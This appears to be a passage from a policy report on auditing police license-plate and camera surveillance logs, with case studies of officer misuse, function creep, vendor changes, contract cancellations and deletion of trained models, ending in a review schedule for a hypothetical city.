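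The three laws also deal with conflicting powers. The toll law overrides every other statute, and the other two list their exceptions. Medicaid's policy and Singapore's promise did neither, so a general power that officials had forgotten or played down overrode them.

The wording let a judge decide by looking at the request. The judge could see that a list of every large electricity user in a zip code can't concern a particular suspect, or that the address field was blank. Germany's constitutional court took a similar approach when it required specific facts before police could run automated analysis on the data they held.

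Finally, someone outside the two bodies involved could enforce the rule. Sacramento's utility and police were content with their arrangement, and only the customers had a reason to sue. The Mainz case suggests what happens without an outside enforcer, since the health office and the police both wanted to help and the guests found out only when detectives called them.

The invented city could apply all of this in an ordinance that lets staff use camera footage, and anything software derives from it, only to time traffic signals. Staff could release it to police only for a named case involving death, serious injury or a missing person. The ordinance could give anyone the cameras record the right to sue, so that a judge would not turn them away as Judge Chang turned away the community group. It could also require the department to publish each refusal and each release.

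However, the city couldn't copy the best sentence in the German law, because a city council can't override a national statute or a court order the way a national parliament can override its own earlier laws. If a prosecutor had a valid order for a month of footage, the ordinance would not stop them. The three-day retention period would matter more, because the city would have only three days of footage to hand over.

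## Auditing searches and undoing a use that has spread

Sacramento's utility broke a clear statute for about a decade and stopped only after an outside lawsuit. In most camera systems, the search log is the best evidence of what users do, and an auditor can use it to find both abuse and function creep. Abuse, such as an officer looking up a former partner, usually appears as one person's odd pattern of searches. Function creep appears as a change in what many users do, often with their managers' approval, so the auditor has to compare the log with the system's original purpose and with older logs.

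### Reading a log

The easiest sign to spot is a user the inventory doesn't list. *NorCal ALPR Audit Pt. 1*, a review of ten northern California police agencies by the nonprofit Secure Justice, found that out-of-state or federal agencies had searched the license plate data of nine. State law doesn't allow police to share this data with them. The tenth agency, Napa, had released only one month of logs. In Rohnert Park, out-of-state and federal agencies made 34.6% of the outside searches (665,365 of 1,924,949).

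When an officer searches a whole network, every agency in it logs the search. Houston's police searched Auburn's data 991,211 times, probably without any particular interest in Auburn. Adding several agencies' totals would count the same search many times, so Secure Justice compares the share of searches that outsiders made.

Some unexpected users work for the vendor. Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects police search logs, reports that Flock accounts ran hundreds of searches on the network of Dunwoody, Georgia, in 2025. More than 400 came from a business development executive. These searches may have been sales demonstrations, but the city would have to ask to find out.

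Searches on another agency's behalf are harder to detect. WYSU (2026) reported that an audit in Columbus, Ohio, found no searches by ICE itself. But the Border Patrol and other federal agencies had searched the city's data more than 700 times since November 2023, and agencies with ICE partnership agreements had searched it another 600 times. Many of those 600 searches may have been for ordinary police work, but the auditor could check this only from the reasons given for each search.

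The reasons recorded for searches are often useless. *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites a residents' group in Joplin, Missouri. The group found that 85% of the city's searches had a one-word reason, such as "suspicious" or "drugs", and that less than 3% were linked to a criminal case.

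A specific reason can be more revealing. EFF found that several police agencies had searched license plate data for background checks on job applicants. The sheriff's office in Jefferson County, Missouri, ran six searches across 2,853 networks and gave the reason as "employment". The officers recorded this use openly, having come to treat a tool for finding wanted cars as a way to vet job applicants. This is a much better example of function creep than stalking.

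Offensive search reasons in a log suggest that nobody reads it. According to an EFF analysis that Techdirt published, more than 80 agencies entered reasons containing stereotypes about Romani people between June 2024 and October 2025.

Another sign is a falling threshold, like the one that drew more and more Sacramento homes into the search for cannabis growers. In a camera log, the equivalents are searches for less serious offences, over longer periods and across more cameras. 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock* describes how a sheriff's office looked for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. The logged reason was "had an abortion, search for female". According to logs that EFF obtained, the first search covered one week of data from 17,684 cameras, and the second covered a month from 83,345.

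The auditor should also count searches that start without a suspect, where the query gives only a place, a period, a description or a pattern, and no plate. Police have good reason to run such a search when a witness reports a white van, so the auditor should track how many of these searches are not linked to an incident.

### What a log has to record

Many logs lack the fields needed for these checks. WAMC's *Rollout of Troy Flock camera audit leads to arguments, accusations* (2026) lists what the city council in Troy, New York, received about 826 police searches. The data gave the number of networks, the period, the type of incident, any filters, and the time and place of each search, but not the officer or the plate. A council member could work out that police ran an average of about ten searches per case across 81 cases, but not whether one officer kept looking up the same car.

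Since 11 December 2025, Flock has left officers' names, plates and vehicle descriptions out of the logs that show camera owners who else searched their network, according to a police reply quoted in Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. The stated aim was to protect officers and active investigations, which is fair, since a published list of plates would reveal whom police are looking for. But Flock could instead replace each officer's name and each plate with a code that stays the same throughout the log, and give the key to an independent auditor. Anyone reading the log could then see that one user had searched for the same car 600 times, without learning the user's name or the car's plate.

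A log that an auditor can use for all the checks above would record:

- the user, the user's employer, and any person or agency for whom the user is searching;
- a case number, a reason from a fixed list, and a sentence in the user's own words;
- the exact plate, description or prompt, with the period and the cameras covered;
- the number of results, and whether the user exported any;
- for an agent, every tool call, linked to the request that caused it and the version of the model;
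- every search that the software blocked, and every change to the sharing settings.

The log must also be kept longer than the data it describes. A police chief in Georgia searched for a former girlfriend's car over about 13 months, so a log kept for only 90 days, like the invented city's, would have lost most of the evidence.

### Who finds the problems

The Washington Post counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of misusing plate readers or charged with doing so. Forty-six had used Flock and the others rival products. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers were spying on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners or women they wanted to meet.

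Outsiders found many of the cases. The woman in Georgia learned about the searches from a text in which the chief said he had used Flock. She later looked up her plate on Have I Been Flocked and found that he had searched for her and her teenage daughter about 600 times. State agents arrested him in November 2025, and he died before a trial. In Joplin, residents found that one user had made a quarter of the department's searches and that two plates accounted for 542 searches at odd hours, according to Arkansas Grita's *Police investigation finds Joplin officer improperly used surveillance tool*. The Institute for Justice describes a Florida deputy who was arrested for searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date, after newspaper reporters noticed unusual patterns in the audit data.

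404 Media found the immigration searches of 2025 and first reported the Texas abortion search. An Associated Press report on the blog Ethics, Info, Tech says that an audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found in August 2025 that Customs and Border Protection had accessed the state's license plate data. The audit concluded that the access broke state law, according to recommendations to the City of Berkeley (2026).

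Police departments often don't audit their license plate searches. Thirteen American states require these audits, but a requirement doesn't ensure that they happen. The police policy in San Mateo, California, called for quarterly audits, yet *SMPD ALPR Investigation*, a report by residents, found no record of any for more than 13 years.

Other departments check too few searches. *Biannual Flock Audit* (Goin, 2026), a police sergeant's memo from Lincoln, California, reported that 15 randomly chosen searches all had a legitimate purpose, though two lacked a case number. A sample that small would probably miss questionable searches if they were rare. In Atlanta, the city flagged about 79 of 115,578 searches, or 0.07%, for further review, according to *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (Abusaid, 2026). If Lincoln's rate were the same, 15 random searches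 would have about a 1% chance of including at least one that warranted further review. Lincoln would need to check about 4,400 searches for a 95% chance.

Auditing a random sample of searches works well for finding common problems. To find a stalker, it is better to count how often each user searched for each plate and start with the highest counts, where the Georgia chief would have appeared at once.

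Atlanta's police have since set up monthly audits and tightened access, according to 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026). In mid-November they expected to finish investigating the flagged searches within 60 days.

Someone outside the operator needs to see the full log, because the people in charge may be the ones misusing the system. A Georgia woman asked the Post, "Who do you turn the chief of police in to?" In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged a detective with misusing Flock after he investigated a colleague for the same thing. This person could be a city auditor, a privacy board member or a state inspector, as long as the head of the department can't dismiss them.

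The public also needs a version of the search log, since journalists and residents have found so much in these records. But Have I Been Flocked's *Data update* (2026) reports that San Jose's police released 133,495 searches with every reason and plate blacked out, and that only 25.7% had a case number. NOTUS reported that police in Washington, D.C., refused to release any searches. People should at least be able to ask who has searched for their plate, with a delay if an investigation is still open.

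Even a careful owner can audit only some of the searches run on its system. *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026), from the campaign site DeFlock The USA, describes a South Carolina town that uses civilian audits and software that looks for anomalies. Neither covers the outside agencies that search the town's cameras. The town could ask those agencies to explain a sample of their searches, and cut off access for any that don't answer.

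### Set reasons, case numbers and misuse detection

In June 2025, Flock tried to block improper searches based on the reasons officers entered. The ACLU writes that officers found they could type "investigation" or even "hehehe" instead. Flock then replaced the text box with a menu, whose categories now follow the FBI's crime-reporting system, according to TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason* (2026).

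A menu of search reasons lets an auditor count how many searches concerned theft or murder, which was impossible when most entries were "inv". But an officer can still choose a false reason. One Wisconsin officer admitted labelling searches for a girlfriend as "welfare" checks, according to a criminal complaint. The town of Tiburon, California, presented the menu as a limit on what outside agencies could search for, but Local News Matters found that the limits "appear to be artificial".

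The menu also keeps evidence out of the log. Reporters discovered the immigration and abortion searches from the words officials had typed. An officer who has to pick a crime category leaves no such explanation, so a log should keep the officer's own words beside the category.

Flock will soon require a case number for every search, with exceptions for emergencies. *Flock Safety cuts data retention to seven days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Garrett Langley, the chief executive, had resisted the rule and now concedes "we got this one wrong". A false case number is easier to disprove than a false reason, provided that someone compares the numbers with the case files. But a number proves only that a case exists, and both Texas searches for the woman who had an abortion had case numbers.

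Misuse detection is the most promising of the changes. Flock's Audit Assistance, which began in April 2026, flags patterns such as repeated searches for one vehicle or searches by off-duty officers. KCUR's *A Missouri police department axes Flock cameras after staffer's 'egregious misuse'* (2026) reports that the police chief in St. Charles County learned of a civilian employee's searches two days after Flock told him about the tool. Flock says that Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the tool flagged signs of misconduct. Katko's *Shively police officer arrested after Flock audit uncovers thousands of unauthorized searches* reports that an automated audit in Shively, Kentucky, found more than 2,000 searches involving the mother of an officer's child.

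More than a third of customers used the tool by mid-August, and it will become compulsory for police by the end of the year. A related feature can automatically suspend a user's access.

Nobody knows what share of abusers auditing catches. Flock told a US senator that it keeps no single count of confirmed misuse, and the ACLU points out that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, outsiders can't tell whether auditing detects 95% of them or 5%. If the Post's 46 Flock cases were 95% of the total, there would be about 48 abusers among Flock's 140,000 active users, and if they were 5%, there would be 920. An investor in Flock called the known cases "an infinitesimally small number". That may be right, but 920 abusers, though still under 1% of users, would mean hundreds more people being followed.

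The tool is also poorly suited to detecting function creep, because it looks for abnormal behaviour and a use that has spread through a department is normal there. Six searches for "employment" by a sheriff's office would probably not stand out if the office vets every applicant that way.

Critics object that the operator still polices itself under all of these changes. Langley told Forbes that he didn't think it was Flock's job "to police the police", and Audit Assistance sends its alerts to supervisors in the same department. The Institute for Justice argues in *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026) that abuse will continue until officers need a warrant. Christian Quinn, a former Virginia police commander, replied in the Post that plate searches are usually urgent and a warrant could delay them.

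Quinn's point is strong when police are chasing a car, but much weaker when they search through a month of someone's movements. Even in a chase, a hotlist alert covers most of the need without a search of anyone's past. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor, called Flock's changes "better than the opposite" in Fortune and wanted judicial checks as a minimum, which Missouri's rules don't require. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026), written for the Marshall Project, describes monthly audits, which are the responsibility of the police themselves.

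### Switching off and cancelling

An audit may show that a use should end. The quickest remedy is to switch it off, but only whoever controls the system can do that. In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that New Orleans police had been getting live alerts from cameras that compared passing faces with a watchlist, although a 2022 ordinance allowed face recognition only in searches for particular suspects. The police chief had paused the alerts a few weeks earlier. A council member later withdrew a proposal to legalise them, at least for now. Laperruque (2026) credits public backlash for the shutdown in *Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow*. But the cameras belonged to Project NOLA, a private nonprofit, so the police could stop receiving alerts but could not remove the system.

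According to the recommendations to Berkeley, Flock turned a camera in Eugene, Oregon, back on after the police had ordered it off, and the police learned of this from a resident. Covering the lens or cutting the power is more reliable than changing a setting.

Cancelling a use before it starts leaves the least to undo. In October 2025, Flock and Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, announced a plan to let police who use Flock ask Ring owners for video. They dropped it in February 2026 after a backlash, according to Newsroom America's summary of NPR's reporting. Ring said that no customer's video had reached Flock, so there was none to recover. However, Ring kept a similar way for police to request video through Axon, which makes police equipment.

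Dozens of cities have cancelled Flock contracts, Laperruque writes. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) connects the trend to the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. St. Charles County's police dropped the cameras after finding the employee's searches. Some departments have not ruled out using the cameras again, and KUAF's *Pea Ridge Police Department to end use of Flock technology* (2026) says that one in Arkansas stopped "at least for now". A representative of the Columbus police said it was "beyond dispute" that cancelling would mean solving fewer crimes. The studies of plate readers support a more modest claim, mainly about cars and robberies.

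A vendor may keep rights to a city's data after the contract ends. Secure Justice graded seven Flock agreements, checking for problems that included perpetual and irrevocable licences to local data. Three failed in every category. A city should settle data rights before signing, because it has little leverage afterwards.

A city that cancels or bans one product also leaves its police free to buy the same function elsewhere. Flock says it won't add face recognition to its devices, but *Surveillance Finds a Way* (Koebler, 2026) reports that another company, VIDIZMO, offers police face recognition on footage exported from Flock. A ban on the function, such as "no searching for people by face, whoever supplies the software", would cover both companies' products.

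### Deleting the data and the models

Deleting an archive stops future searches of it but doesn't remove results already copied into case files, other agencies' databases or reports. The Texas sheriff's office used an AI tool to help write a police report about the abortion case, so part of the account is now text that no camera retention rule covers. To find such copies, the archive's owner needs the export field in the log and the provenance records.

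A model trained on the data is harder to deal with. Training spreads the influence of each image across millions of numbers, so an engineer can't simply remove one city's footage. The reliable way to remove its influence is to discard the model and train another without that footage.

The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models built from people's photos or videos. In a case settled in 2021, it alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, had used customers' photos to develop face recognition, misled them about when it applied the technology, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos from closed accounts and any face-recognition models or algorithms developed with users' photos. Under a 2023 settlement, Ring had to delete models derived from videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully.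 The pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition to look for shoplifters, had to delete its images and the models built from them, and tell outside companies to do the same. It also accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

These orders take away the product of a forbidden use, which a fine doesn't do, but the business that grew out of that use can survive, as Everalbum's did. By then the company had become Paravision, a face-recognition company, and it said it had already released a newer model trained without Ever users' photos. An order also binds only the company it names, and it depends on that company knowing which data went into which model. The invented city's earlier decision not to let the video company train on its footage is therefore a better safeguard than a promise to delete the model later.

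### The invented city's review schedule

The transport department first replaces its search log, which did not record the reasons for searches, with one that has all the fields above and keeps entries for three years. It gives the city auditor, who reports to the council, direct access to the new log.

| When | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Control-room manager, with a copy to the city auditor | Count searches by user and plate, list blocked calls, and export the sharing settings |
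| Every three months | City auditor | Read 300 random searches and every release of video to police, and compare both with the promise in the inventory |
| After every software update | Lead systems engineer | Repeat the volunteer tests and the check of tool combinations |
| Every year | Council committee, in public | Renew or end each approved use, after seeing the numbers of searches, refusals and late requests |
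| When a contract ends | Contract manager | Get written confirmation that the company has deleted video, backups, vectors and any models trained on them |

If 1% of searches were improper, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The monthly count covers the rarer case of one person following one car.

Some events can't wait for the calendar. Each of these suspends the affected use until the council committee has decided on it in public:

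- a kind of user or an outside body appears in the log that the inventory doesn't list;
- the agent gets a new tool, or an existing tool starts to return a new kind of data;
- a volunteer test produces a correct answer about a person that the old model couldn't give;
- more than 5% of a month's searches have no incident or traffic task behind them;
- the disclosure officer refuses three requests of the same kind within a year, which suggests that someone should argue for the new use openly;
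- anyone proposes to keep video for longer, or another company buys or replaces the video company;
- anyone finds a copy of the data that nobody had recorded.

If the committee hasn't decided within 60 days, the use ends. Otherwise a busy committee could approve it by doing nothing.

Once a year the engineers also switch the agent off for a day and note who complains. If the parking office calls to ask about its missing list, the department has found a use that nobody approved.
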